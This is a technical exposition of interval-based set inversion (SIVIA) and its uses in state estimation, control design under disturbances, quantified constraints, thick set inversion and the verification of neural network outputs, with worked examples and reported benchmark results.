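For f(x) = x² − x on [0, 2], the boundary points have outputs 0 and 2, and the singular point 0.5 has output −0.25. The interval [0.5, 1.5] avoids all three outputs and contains f(1.5) = 0.75, so every value in it is reachable. The interval [−0.1, 0.1] fails the test because it contains the boundary output f(0) = 0, although all its values are reachable. The test succeeds if we use only the inputs [0.6, 2]. Their boundary outputs, −0.24 and 2, lie outside [−0.1, 0.1], they include no singular point, and f(1) = 0 lies inside it.

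The input box therefore matters, and the algorithm chooses it automatically. It cuts the input region into pieces and computes an output box for each piece. This box is generally larger than the piece's true image, so the algorithm enlarges the piece before applying the test. In practice it uses a stricter version of the test, which encloses the Jacobian in a matrix of intervals and can succeed only if no matrix in that enclosure is singular, so outputs that come only from singular points can't pass.

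Goldsztejn and Jaulin tested the algorithm on an arm that slides along a rail and rotates, with a disc-shaped obstacle in its way. The inner area was 64% of the outer area at ε = 0.1, which took about one second to compute, and 97% at ε = 0.00625, which took 40 seconds. Part of the image's edge came from singular points. Small boxes piled up there, and the computing time grew roughly with the square of 1/ε, although the edge is only a curve.

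The paper presents prediction in state estimation as a hoped-for use of the method. But a disturbance counts as an extra input, which gives f more inputs than outputs, and according to the paper this case would require serious changes.

### Contractor Filters

The Contractor Filters that Rohou introduced in October 2026 avoid ImageSp by treating prediction as set inversion, even when the disturbances matter. A state is possible now if running the motion backwards from it, with at least one admissible input, leads to a state that was possible before. The program therefore needs only an inclusion function for the backward motion that covers every admissible input. In continuous time, this means solving differential equations with guaranteed bounds on the numerical error.

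After each step, the earlier method replaces the set of possible states with a union of boxes, which enlarges the set slightly. A Contractor Filter instead stores the composition of contractors that describes the set, and computes boxes only when they are needed. As measurements accumulate, this composition gets longer and slower to evaluate. The program can then pave the current set once and continue from the paving, which may add impossible states but never loses a possible one.

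To handle outliers, the filter assumes that at most q readings are wrong in any window of ℓ consecutive readings. It carries each reading in the window forward to the present and takes their q-relaxed intersection. The result can include impossible states, because the filter may carry the readings forward with different inputs. For example, suppose one piece of information places a robot at 0, another places it at 1 at the same moment, and the robot then moves an unknown distance between 0 and 1. The two contradict each other, so the correct set is empty. Carrying them forward separately, however, gives [0, 1] and [1, 2], which share the point 1.

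Rohou compared the Contractor Filter with a particle filter, which represents the robot's position by many weighted random samples. A particle filter can follow several possible positions at once, but it may lose a position represented by few samples when the program redraws them. Both filters received the same simulated data, with one gross outlier in every eight readings. The Contractor Filter used ℓ = 10 and q = 2, and its bounds extended two standard deviations on each side.

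In some runs the ordinary errors also had a constant bias, given below as a percentage of the error bound. Neither filter was given this bias as an input. Each figure is the percentage of 100 runs in which the particle filter, using 100,000 samples, kept track of the true position.

| Problem | No bias | Low bias | Medium bias | High bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances to one beacon (bias 15, 35, 50%) | 99 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
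| Height of distinctive terrain (bias 10, 20, 30%) | 95 | 87 | 82 | 66 |
| Height of repetitive terrain (bias 10, 20, 30%) | 52 | 43 | 36 | 29 |

The Contractor Filter kept the true position in every run. However, the simulation cut off all ordinary errors at the assumed bounds and never put more than two outliers in a window. The theorem guarantees that the filter can't lose the true position under these conditions, so the result is evidence that the program works correctly, but not that the bounds would hold on a real robot.

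The two filters also had different criteria for success. The particle filter succeeded if at least one sample was within a few metres of the robot at every reading, while the Contractor Filter only had to return a set that contained the robot, however large. On the repetitive terrain, that set averaged about 30 square metres when the program had half a second for each paving, and less than one square metre when it had a full second.

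With one beacon, the error bound was 4 metres, so a bias of 35% was only 1.4 metres. The particle filter failed because it assumed errors centred on zero, and using more samples doesn't correct that assumption. Rohou notes that some particle filters estimate such a bias, and that he deliberately left bias estimation out of the comparison.

### Bounds and probabilities

Real errors can exceed two standard deviations. If the errors in the beacon distances had been independent and Gaussian without a cut-off, about 4.6% would have exceeded the bounds. A quarter of the ten-reading windows contain two outliers, the most that q = 2 allows. In each of those windows, there would be about a 31% chance that at least one of the other eight readings also had an error outside its bounds, in which case the filter could exclude the true position.

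Jaulin accepts that a bounded set cannot replace an unbounded probability density, and proposes a probabilistic approach that can still use outlier-robust set methods. The q-relaxed intersection suggests a way to combine the two. Suppose ten readings have independent Gaussian errors, bounds of two standard deviations and no gross outliers. The probability that at most q errors exceed their bounds is 63% for q = 0, 93% for q = 1 and 99% for q = 2, and the relaxed set contains the true position with at least that probability. The calculation assumes independence, which fails if one fault, such as an outdated map, corrupts many readings at once.

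Widening the bounds to three standard deviations also reduces the 31% chance to about 2%, but it makes each ring of possible positions 50% thicker. A probabilistic filter avoids this trade-off and also ranks the possible positions. But for a robot that has to avoid a cliff, the set is more useful if someone can justify the bounds.

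## Control design and requirements that must hold for every disturbance

In control design, the engineer chooses some of the unknowns, such as controller gains, rather than using data to narrow down their true values as in estimation. Set inversion gives her every choice that meets the requirement. Other unknowns, such as wind or friction, can take any value within their bounds, and the design has to work for all of those values.

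### Stability from the Routh table

A controlled system is stable if it settles back to its resting state after a small push. If the system is linear with constant coefficients, its motion is a sum of terms that behave like e^(st), one for each root s of its characteristic polynomial. Such a system is therefore stable exactly when every root has a negative real part.

Enclosing the roots for a whole box of gains is awkward, and the Routh table makes it unnecessary. A program fills in this table from the polynomial's coefficients by multiplying, subtracting and dividing, and the system is stable if and only if all the entries in the first column have the same sign. For s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, the first column is

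1, a₂, (a₂a₁ − a₀)/a₂, a₀.

Since the first entry is 1, the others must be positive. Jaulin and Walter therefore let f map the parameters to these entries and let Y be the set of vectors whose entries are all positive, so the preimage f⁻¹(Y) is the set of all stable parameters.

Suppose a controller has gains v and w, and the polynomial is

s³ + vs² + (w − 5v − 13)s + w.

With v and w positive, the system is stable when v(w − 5v − 13) − w is positive, that is, when

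vw − 5v² − 13v − w > 0.

At gains (4, 50), the left side of the stability condition is 200 − 80 − 52 − 50 = 18, so the system is stable. At (4, 40) it is 160 − 80 − 52 − 40 = −12, so the system is unstable. On the box [3, 3.1] × [49, 50], interval arithmetic gives [8.65, 22], which is entirely positive, so SIVIA accepts every pair of gains in the box. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot, 2026) reports paving [2, 10] × [40, 50] for this problem in 25 milliseconds. At ε = 0.1, 1.3% of the region remained undecided.

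The coefficients can depend on the parameters in any way that a program can compute. Jaulin and Walter contrast this with Kharitonov's theorem, a stability result for polynomials whose coefficients vary independently, each within an interval. Here w appears in two coefficients, so they don't vary independently. Jaulin and Walter also credit S. Faedo with using an early version of interval analysis to derive sufficient conditions for stability from the same table.

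Suppose the engineer knows the 13 only as a number u between 12.5 and 13.5. The gains must keep the system stable for every such u. Since v is positive, the worst case is u = 13.5, and (4, 50) still passes with 16. We can find the worst case here from the formula, but for most requirements we can't. Walter and Jaulin (1994), in *Guaranteed Characterization of Stability Domains via Set Inversion*, extend the Routh approach to controllers that stabilise every model in a given class.

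### Regions of attraction

For a nonlinear system, the Routh table describes only the linear approximation near a resting point, so it doesn't show how far from that point the system can start and still return. The set of starting states from which the system returns is called the region of attraction.

The usual way to certify part of this region is with a Lyapunov function L, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Qiu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization with Closed-loop DOA Enlargement*, use SIVIA to find the pairs of state x and control u for which

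L(f(x, u)) − L(x) ≤ −α,

where f(x, u) is the next state and α is a tiny positive number. This alone isn't enough, because the next state might be one from which no control makes L fall again. The program therefore discards the pairs whose next state leaves the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each round is another set inversion.

Their example is the one-dimensional system

xₖ₊₁ = −sin(2xₖ) − xₖuₖ − 0.2xₖ − uₖ² + uₖ,

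with x and u both in [−2, 2]. For L(x) = x² and ε = 0.01, the estimated region is [−2, 0.1406] ∪ [1.07, 2]. An older method, which accepts only sets of the form L(x) ≤ c, gives [−0.1406, 0.1406]. For x² such a set is a symmetric interval, so it has to stop at the first state where L can't fall.

The gap between 0.1406 and 1.07 comes from the choice of L. At x = 0.5, every control takes the next state to about −0.88 or lower, which is farther from 0, so x² rises. But −0.88 lies in the estimated region, so the system can still reach 0 from there. Qiu and colleagues then searched polynomials of degree four for a better L and found one whose estimate covers all of [−2, 2]. The step from 0.5 to −0.88 reduces this L from 1.13 to 0.44.

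The boxes prove only part of this result. No box touching 0 can pass the test, because L is already zero at 0 and can't fall. Qiu and colleagues leave out a small interval, [−0.023, 0.023] in the first run, and assume a linear controller handles it. This is plausible, since their linear controller shrinks a small x to about a third of its size at each step. Outside the interval, they fit a smooth controller to points chosen from the boxes. All 200 simulated runs with this controller converged, but they did not prove that the fitted curve stays inside the boxes.

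### Invariant sets and backward reachable sets

Sometimes the system only has to stay within safe limits forever. A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some control keeps the next state in it. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (Li and Liu, 2016) studies systems whose controller switches between finitely many modes, each with its own function. The states that can enter a set in one step are the union of the preimages of that set under these functions. To find the largest controlled invariant set within the safe limits, the program starts with the set of safe states, removes every state outside the union of its preimages, and repeats this with the states that are left.

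Suppose a quantity doubles at each step, and the controller can then add 1.2, subtract 1.2 or do nothing. The quantity must stay in [−1, 1]. The preimages of [−1, 1] under the three modes are [−1.1, −0.1], [0.1, 1.1] and [−0.5, 0.5]. Together they cover [−1, 1], so the whole interval is invariant. Without the controller, the set of starting values that stay in [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, [−0.25, 0.25] after two, and only 0 in the limit.

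With the controller, every state in [−1, 1] also has a mode that sends it to a point inside the interval at least 0.2 from both ends. Li and Liu's guarantee of a nonempty inner approximation requires a positive margin of this kind. If the system only rotates the state about the origin, every disc centred there is invariant, but states on the rim of a disc stay on the rim, so the margin is zero and the algorithm returns the empty set.

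Li and Liu tested the method on an inverted pendulum that had to stay within 0.05 radians of upright, with an angular velocity below 0.01 radians per second. At ε = 0.001, the program used 156 boxes and took 1.9 seconds to find an invariant set that covered 99.2% of the region within these limits. It also recorded which modes work in each box, which gives the controller directly. A method that replaces the states with cells of a fixed grid, each 0.001 wide, used 1,881 cells, took 41 seconds and covered 2.8% of the region.

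That comparison depends partly on the bound Li and Liu chose for how far nearby trajectories spread, which they call conservative. On a voltage converter, their program took 43.9 seconds, while the existing grid tool CoSyMA took 8.3. The pendulum guarantee applies to an approximate model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so it doesn't cover the real pendulum or what happens between steps.

Repeatedly taking the preimage of a target, without discarding any states, gives the backward reachable set, which contains all the states that can reach the target. In continuous time, there is usually no formula for the function to invert. A program can enclose the solutions of the differential equation instead, but it must then divide time as well as the state space.

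*Bracketing backward reach sets of a dynamical system*, by Le Mézo, Jaulin and Zerr, avoids integrating over time. It covers the state space with boxes whose shared faces have "doors" through which trajectories may pass. Interval arithmetic bounds the direction of motion in each box.

- **Outer approximation.** The program opens the doors of every box that touches the target and keeps all the others closed. It then works backwards, opening each door through which a trajectory could reach one that is already open. When no more doors open, the states that remain shut off can't reach the target.
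- **Inner approximation.** The program starts with all doors open and looks for trajectories that never reach the target. It closes the doors of boxes inside the target, and then removes the states from which the motion must lead to closed doors. Every state removed in this way is certain to reach the target.

The user can stop the inner computation at any time, because each removal is already proved. Stopping the outer computation early could leave out states that reach the target.

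### A control for every disturbance

With disturbances included, the problem becomes quantified set inversion. In its most common form, it asks for

{x : for every w in W there is a u in U with f(x, u, w) in Y},

where w is the disturbance and u the control. "For every" and "there is" are quantifiers, and their order matters. Suppose x + u + w must lie in [−0.5, 0.5], with u and w both in [−1, 1]. If the controller sees w first, it can set u = −w, and the solutions are the x in [−0.5, 0.5]. If it has to choose u before w is known, there are no solutions, because w alone moves the sum across an interval of width 2.

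Plain SIVIA can't solve even this problem. If it substitutes the intervals for u and w into the formula, it gets [x − 2, x + 2] for a single x. This interval is too wide to fit in [−0.5, 0.5], so SIVIA accepts no x, and it rejects x only if |x| > 2.5. All other values of x stay undecided at any tolerance, because the intervals for u and w keep their width.

Goubault and colleagues keep SIVIA's loop but replace its two tests with what they call oracles. They first rewrite the requirement that f lie in Y as f − z = 0 for some z in Y, which makes z one more "there is" variable. Each oracle then evaluates f − z at the centre of all the intervals and calculates how far each variable can move that value by multiplying a bound on the slope by half the width of the variable's interval. "There is" variables help to reach 0, so they widen the interval of values that can be guaranteed, while "for every"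 variables work against this and narrow it.

- **Inside oracle.** All of the box [x] has to work, so x counts as a "for every" variable. To be safe, the oracle uses the smallest slopes for the variables that help and the largest for those that hurt. If the resulting interval contains 0, the box is inside.
- **Outside oracle.** Here x counts as a "there is" variable, and the oracle swaps the largest and smallest slopes. If the resulting interval doesn't contain 0, the box is outside.

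In the example with x + u + w, all the slopes have size 1. For the box [−0.4, 0.4], u and z add 1 + 0.5 and x and w subtract 0.4 + 1, which leaves the interval [−0.1, 0.1]. The inside oracle therefore accepts the box at the first test. For longer chains of quantifiers, Goubault and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation.

The running example in their paper asks for all x such that, for every p in [0, 1/4],

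p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) lies in [−1/4, 1/4].

The solutions form three separate intervals, roughly [0.92, 1.16], [1.73, 2.19] and [2.89, 3.11]. For the box [17/18, 19/18], the inside oracle computes the following:

| Variable | Quantifier | Slope used | Half-width | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | for every | 2.343 | 0.056 | −0.130 |
| p | for every | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.063 |
| z | there is | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

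The effects add up to about 0.057, and the value at the centre is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the interval is about [−0.042, 0.073]. It contains 0, so the box is inside. For the box [0, 1/2], the outside oracle gives [0.625, 6.625], which doesn't contain 0, so that box is outside.

### Splitting the disturbance and the control

The oracles lose precision when the disturbance and control intervals are wide, so it makes sense to cut those intervals too. But the effect of a cut depends on the variable's quantifier.

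The statement that for every x in [−1, 1] there is a y in [−1, 1] with x + y = 0 is true, because y = −x works. If the interval for y is split into [−1, 0] and [0, 1], neither half is enough for every x, because x = −0.5 requires y = 0.5 and x = 0.5 requires y = −0.5. One sufficient half would have proved the statement, but the failure of both doesn't disprove it. The inside oracle can therefore try pieces of a "there is" variable's interval one at a time and accept the box if any piece works, though it may miss some boxes that it should have accepted.

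We can split the interval for x in this statement, because the statement is true on [−1, 1] exactly when it is true on both halves. This no longer works if y must be chosen before x. Suppose a single y must keep x + y in [−0.5, 0.5] for every x in [−1, 1]. We can take y = 0.5 on [−1, 0] and y = −0.5 on [0, 1], but no single y works on both. So a statement can hold on every piece of a "for every" variable's interval and still fail on the whole interval. If it fails on any piece, however, it also fails on the whole interval, so the outside oracle can use such splits to reject boxes.

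Goubault and colleagues cut both kinds of variable in the same test by fixing one kind at midpoints. The inside oracle replaces each piece of a "there is" variable with its midpoint, because one value that works is enough. This leaves only "for every" variables, which the program can cut freely. The outside oracle fixes the "for every" variables instead, because one bad disturbance is enough to rule out a box.

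This table gives the running time and the share of the search region left undecided in the running example. In the "one kind" column, the inside oracle cuts only "there is" variables and the outside oracle cuts only "for every" variables. The tolerance is the same for p and x.

| ε | No cuts | One kind | Both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹ | 19% in 0.001 s | 15.6% in 0.002 s | 12.5% in 0.004 s |
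| 10⁻² | 7.0% in 0.003 s | 4.3% in 0.027 s | 1.2% in 0.064 s |
| 10⁻³ | 6.1% in 0.021 s | 3.0% in 2.0 s | 0.1% in 1.0 s |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.0% in 0.158 s | 3.0% in 233 s | 0.0% in 31 s |

We can work out by hand why the first two methods level off at 6% and 3%. If c = −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), the exact condition is that c lies in [−0.25, 0.1875]. Without cuts, even for a single point x, the inside oracle accepts only if c is in about [−0.203, 0.172], and the outside oracle rejects only if c is outside about [−0.266, 0.234]. The values in between stay undecided at any tolerance. Cutting p in the outside oracle makes its limits exact, which removes half of this undecided range. The inside oracle doesn't improve, because the only parameter is a "for every" variable, which it can't cut under the "one kind" rule. Cutting both kinds makes the inside oracle's limits exact too.

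At the finest tolerance, cutting both kinds was also faster, taking 31 seconds compared with 233 for cutting one. Goubault and colleagues suggest that slopes are easier to bound when half the variables are fixed, and that the less precise method takes much longer to discard boxes. The cuts in p needn't be as fine as those in x. With ε = 10⁻⁴ for x and only 0.1 for p, cutting both kinds leaves 0.9% undecided.

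The difference is larger for a robot arm with three segments, a problem they took from Benhamou and colleagues. The task is to find the points of a square that stay at least 0.5 away from the moving hand at every time t in [0, 2]. At ε = 0.1, the results were:

| Method | Undecided | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cuts | 93% | 0.165 s |
| One kind | 52% | 3.1 s |
| Both kinds | 9.2% | 5.3 s |

Only the last method proved any points safe, because time is again a "for every" variable and the problem has no "there is" parameter. At ε = 0.01, it reduced the undecided share to 0.8% in 291 seconds. The program was an unoptimised prototype, so optimising it should shorten these times.

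Fixing the control at midpoints has a drawback: the inside oracle then requires one control to work for every disturbance, even if the real controller could see the disturbance first. This drawback doesn't appear in these two examples because neither has a control. In the example with x + u + w, no fixed u works, so the midpoint version would accept nothing, while the version without cuts accepted [−0.4, 0.4] at once.

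### Eliminating the quantifiers exactly

Symbolic quantifier elimination rewrites a condition with quantifiers as an equivalent one without them. Another problem from Benhamou and colleagues shows how much computation this can save. A point (x, y) must stay at least 0.5 away from an object that moves all the way round a circle of radius 2.5 centred at the origin. Goubault and colleagues' program, which cuts both the free and the quantified variables, took 25 seconds at ε = 0.1 and left 6.0% of the region undecided. At ε = 0.01, it took 3,100 seconds and left 0.4% undecided.

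A little geometry eliminates the time variable. A point at distance r from the origin is |r − 2.5| away from the circle, so the condition is r ≤ 2 or r ≥ 3, or

x² + y² ≤ 4 or x² + y² ≥ 9.

These are the points outside the ring from the earlier examples and the points on its edges. Plain SIVIA used 379 box tests to pave a quarter of that ring at ε = 1/8.

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins published in 1975, can do such an elimination automatically for any condition built from polynomial equations and inequalities. The answer is exact even for thin solution sets, for which a paving has no inside boxes. But in the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The method also can't handle most reachability problems, because the solutions of differential equations are rarely algebraic.

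In 2005, Herrero, Jaulin and colleagues published an earlier form of quantified set inversion that also used boxes. According to Goubault and colleagues, it allows only one change of quantifier and needs an explicit formula, usually a rational function. Goubault and colleagues' method allows any number of changes and needs only a value at the centre and bounds on the slopes. A program can compute these for the solution of a differential equation without a formula for that solution.

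One example is a vehicle that drives at speed 1, almost straight along the x axis, while a disturbance changes its speed along that axis by up to 0.01. It must reach a position between 0.49 and 1 within half a time unit. One test with the inside oracle proves that every starting position in [0.05, 0.1] succeeds. The true set is larger. Even the slowest vehicle covers 0.495, so every start in the search region above about −0.005 succeeds. A full paving could recover more of this set, since the oracle's bounds are tighter on smaller boxes.

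In a related example, the goal is to find which positions and headings the same vehicle can reach within two time units whatever the disturbance, starting from a much larger region. For x, the program proved in 2.6 milliseconds that the range contains [−0.96, 2.96] and lies in [−1.01, 3.01]. The bounds for y were looser: the range contains [−0.99, 0.99] and lies in [−1.94, 1.94]. Setting each variable to its extreme value shows that the exact range for y under the paper's approximate model is [−1.46, 1.46], so the program certified only about two thirds of it.

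### When the function itself is uncertain

In some problems there is no control to choose, and the user wants to know which points certainly meet the requirement and which only might. *Thick set inversion* (Desrochers and Jaulin, 2017) treats both f and Y as uncertain. For each x, f(x) is known only to lie in an interval, and Y is known only to lie between an inner set and an outer set.

Desrochers and Jaulin's first example is equivalent to a transmitter with a range of 2 located somewhere in the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. A point certainly gets the signal if it is within 2 of every possible position, and might get it if it is within 2 of at least one. They call the region where the signal is possible but not certain the penumbra. More computation can't determine whether points in the penumbra get the signal, because that depends on where the transmitter is.

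Plain SIVIA has no test for the penumbra. For the box [2, 2.1] × [0.5, 0.6], it computes squared distances in [1, 4.77]. This interval contains the limit, 4, so the program keeps cutting the box until the pieces reach the tolerance. The thick version bounds the distances to the nearest and farthest possible positions separately. Throughout the box, the squared distance to the nearest lies in [1, 1.21], which is within range, and the squared distance to the farthest lies in [4.25, 4.77], which is out of range. The whole box is therefore in the penumbra, and the program doesn't have to cut it.

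Desrochers and Jaulin compared the two methods on a problem with an uncertain shift and a target known to lie between discs of radius 1 and 2:

| ε | Plain SIVIA | Thick version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2,215 bisections, 0.003 s | 783 bisections, 0.005 s |
| 0.01 | 470,407 bisections, 0.67 s | 13,383 bisections, 0.18 s |
| 0.001 | 29,722,487 bisections, 42 s | 107,443 bisections, 6.2 s |

Plain SIVIA is faster at coarse tolerances because each of its tests is simpler. As ε shrinks, it has to fill the whole penumbra with tiny boxes, while the thick version needs them only along the edges. When ε fell from 0.005 to 0.001, the number of bisections grew 16-fold for plain SIVIA and fourfold for the thick version. The times are less reliable than the counts, since elsewhere the paper gives 2.1 and 0.19 seconds for ε = 0.1.

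The same approach works for parameter estimation when the measurement times are uncertain. Desrochers and Jaulin fit the motor model's formula, x₁·exp(−x₂t), to five readings whose times are known only as intervals. Parameters certainly agree with the data if they fit every reading at every possible time, and might agree if they fit each reading at some possible time. At ε = 0.1, recognising the penumbra reduced the paving from 10,337 boxes to 2,744.

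The method bounds each output of f separately, so it treats an unknown that affects several outputs as a different unknown in each. If Y is a box, this dependency effect doesn't change which points certainly pass, since each output must stay within its limits for every value of the unknown anyway. But it can add points to the penumbra that could never pass, because the outputs would need different values of the same unknown.

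Desrochers and Jaulin also apply the method to Daurade, an underwater robot that searches the seabed for mines. On a 46-minute mission near Brest in 2015, its sonar covered a 50-metre radius around the robot, but without GPS the error in its position grew to 17 metres. The sonar may or may not have covered the seabed in the penumbra. A smaller ε can't remove this uncertainty, so a team that needs certainty has to search those areas again or find a more accurate record of the robot's position.

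## Inverting a neural network with boxes

A trained neural network is a fixed function of its inputs, so SIVIA can invert it like any other. The network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

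The usual inclusion function for a network is interval bound propagation, which passes intervals through the network layer by layer. To compute the lower endpoint of a weighted sum, the program uses the lower endpoint of every value with a positive weight and the upper endpoint of every value with a negative weight. For the upper endpoint, it does the opposite. Since ReLU never decreases, the program then only needs to apply it to the two endpoints.

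The set Y depends on the question. If an output between 0 and 1 expresses confidence in a class, Y could be [0.8, 1]. To find the inputs that score higher for class A than for class B, the user can require that score A minus score B be positive. Safety rules often have the same form. For example, a robot with an obstacle ahead must not give "forward" the highest score. Subtracting the weights of the two score neurons before propagating intervals can give tighter bounds on the difference, because both scores depend on the same values in the layer below.

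### Two neurons on a square

Take the network

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

on the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], with the requirement y ≥ 1. On this square x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y equals 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. The solutions are the points with x₁ ≥ 0.5 below the diagonal and those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 above it. Their total area is 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625.

Interval bound propagation gives the following for four boxes of width 0.5:

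| Box | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on y | True range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | undecided |
| [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [0.5, 2.5] | [1, 2] | undecided |
| [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | 0 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | undecided |
| [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 2.5] | [1, 2] | inside |

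The inside area is 0.25. The second box also contains only solutions, but the program can't prove it. The box's lower bound of 0.5 combines the smallest value of the first neuron, which occurs only at x₂ = 0, with the smallest value of the second, which occurs only at x₂ = 0.5. This is the dependency effect. Each input occurs only once in each neuron, so the bounds on the individual neurons are exact, but the next layer treats the neurons as independent.

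A program that keeps x₁ and x₂ as symbols avoids this. On the second box, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so relu leaves it unchanged and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Since 2x₁ is at least 1 on this box, the program accepts the box and the inside area rises to 0.5.

Smaller boxes reduce the difference but don't eliminate it. The last column below uses symbolic expressions where the sign of x₁ − x₂ is known and intervals elsewhere.

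| Width of smallest boxes | Inside area, intervals only | Inside area, symbols kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| 1/8 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
| 1/32 | 0.602 | 0.617 |

If the smallest boxes have width w, the inside area with symbols is 0.625 − w/4. The missing w/4 lies along the slanted edge x₁ + x₂ = 1, which the boxes can only approximate in steps. No area is missing along the vertical edge x₁ = 0.5 because the program happens to cut boxes there. With intervals alone, the program also fails to accept the column of boxes just to the right of the vertical edge, which reduces the inside area by another w/2.

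### Deeper networks and slanted boundaries

More layers can make the dependency effect much worse. Suppose every layer replaces two values with their sum and difference, and adds constants large enough to keep everything positive, so that relu changes nothing. Apart from the constants, two such layers turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), which doubles the true width. Interval bound propagation doubles the computed width at every layer, so two layers quadruple it. After ten layers, the true output is 32 times as wide as the input box and the computed output is 1,024 times as wide. If the requirement is a threshold on one of the final values, the layer of undecided boxes is about 32 boxes thick instead of one.

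Boundaries are usually slanted, because a neuron with several nonzero weights switches on along a slanted line or plane. Networks that use only ReLU are made of flat pieces, so polytopes, whose sides can slant, can fit their boundaries exactly. In n dimensions, a flat boundary perpendicular to one axis passes through one box in each column along that axis, while a boundary that slopes equally in every direction passes through about n boxes per column.

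The number of inputs matters most. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

### The domain of validity

Researchers inverted neural networks with intervals before they applied SIVIA to them. *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, 2003) describes an algorithm that turns a trained network into rules, each a box of inputs that lead to a particular output. In one case, a single rule covered 86% of the network's output.

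Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable estimation of a neural network’s domain of validity*, used SIVIA itself. A network's domain of validity is the set of inputs for which the output for some class exceeds a chosen level of certainty. Adam, Likas and Vrahatis later used its volume to judge how well a network generalizes, that is, how well it handles inputs it wasn't trained on. Nasiotis (2023), in *Accelerating SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis)*, gives their main measure as

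G = V/V₀ − l/P,

where V is the total volume of the boxes accepted for all classes, V₀ is the volume of the search region, and l is the number of the P known examples that the network misclassifies or leaves unclassified. The usual method, cross-validation, trains the network repeatedly on part of the data and tests it on the rest, so its result depends on how the data happen to be split. G needs only one trained network and involves no random choices.

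But a large domain of validity shows only that the network is confident over much of the region. Nasiotis used medical data on 310 patients, of whom 210 had an abnormal spine. A network that confidently classified every input as abnormal would have V/V₀ = 1 and l/P = 100/310, so G would be about 0.68. A network that classified all 310 patients correctly but was confident on only 60% of the region would score lower, at 0.60. Volume also weights combinations of measurements that no patient has as heavily as those that patients do have.

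A second measure, E, partly addresses this by measuring how well the network classifies the training examples inside each box, excluding boxes that contain none. The third measure, G·tanh(E), combines the two and is negative if the network classifies its training examples badly enough to make E negative.

Computing G took a long time even for the small network in Nasiotis's experiment, which had six inputs, 30 hidden neurons and two outputs. Y was [0.8, 1]. He compared ordinary SIVIA on one processor with a version for graphics processors (GPUs) that cuts the whole region into a grid of boxes and tests them all in parallel.

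| ε | SIVIA on one processor | Full grid on eight GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 28.5 minutes | 2.1 seconds |
| 0.06 | 15 hours | 6.8 seconds |
| 0.03 | unfinished after 270 hours | 283 seconds |

The batch counts that Nasiotis reports are consistent with inputs scaled to intervals of width 2. If the inputs were scaled this way, the smallest boxes in each row of the table are half as wide in every direction as those in the row before. SIVIA's time grew by a factor of 31.6 from the first row to the second, close to the earlier estimate of 32 for six dimensions. At that rate, the unfinished run would have taken about 470 hours.

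Each halving of the box width multiplies the number of boxes in the grid by 2⁶ = 64, taking it from 1.1 billion to 4.4 trillion in two steps, so the grid's speed advantage over SIVIA should eventually halve each time. The GPU times are also for 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits. Nasiotis considers these precise enough because the smallest number they can store is far below ε, but a guarantee depends on whether every operation rounds outward.

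### One feature at a time

Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, say that inverting a whole network takes an intolerable amount of computation at around ten inputs. They therefore work on one example at a time. They fix all the inputs except one at the example's values and use SIVIA to find which values of the remaining input keep the output in Y. They define the relevance of that input as 1 minus the share of its range that SIVIA accepts, so an input whose whole range is accepted has relevance 0.

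This takes much less computation because the boundary along a single input is usually a few points. Each halving of ε then adds only a few tests, and the work grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Their first experiments used Fisher's Iris data, in which four measurements of a flower determine its species. The network had two hidden neurons, Y was [0.8, 1] and ε was 0.001. For one flower of the species *versicolor*, they found these values:

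| Measurement | Relevance |
| --- | --- |
| Sepal length | 0.249 |
| Sepal width | 0 |
| Petal length | 0.695 |
| Petal width | 0.210 |

Petal length was the most relevant measurement for all three species in this network. In a second network, with eight hidden neurons, the two sepal measurements had no relevance for the species *setosa* but more relevance for *virginica* than in the first network. The method therefore describes the decision rule of one particular network, and two networks trained on the same flowers can have quite different rules. When Adam and Likas added two inputs filled with random numbers, the method showed that these inputs had little effect on the network's output.

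The first network misclassified one flower, which the paper explains by noting that each of the flower's four measurements lies outside the accepted range for the correct species. But this is true of every misclassified example. SIVIA computes each range with the other three measurements fixed at the flower's values, so if any measurement lay inside its range, the network would have classified the flower correctly. The distance from each measurement to the nearest accepted value would be more informative, since it is how much that measurement alone would have to change to correct the error.

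Adam and Likas also tried the method on images of handwritten digits, using a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons that classified 96.9% of the test images correctly. This required 784 runs of SIVIA per image, with ε as small as 0.000001. The relevant pixels were mostly on the digit or along its edges, but some were well away from it, and Adam and Likas did not explain why.

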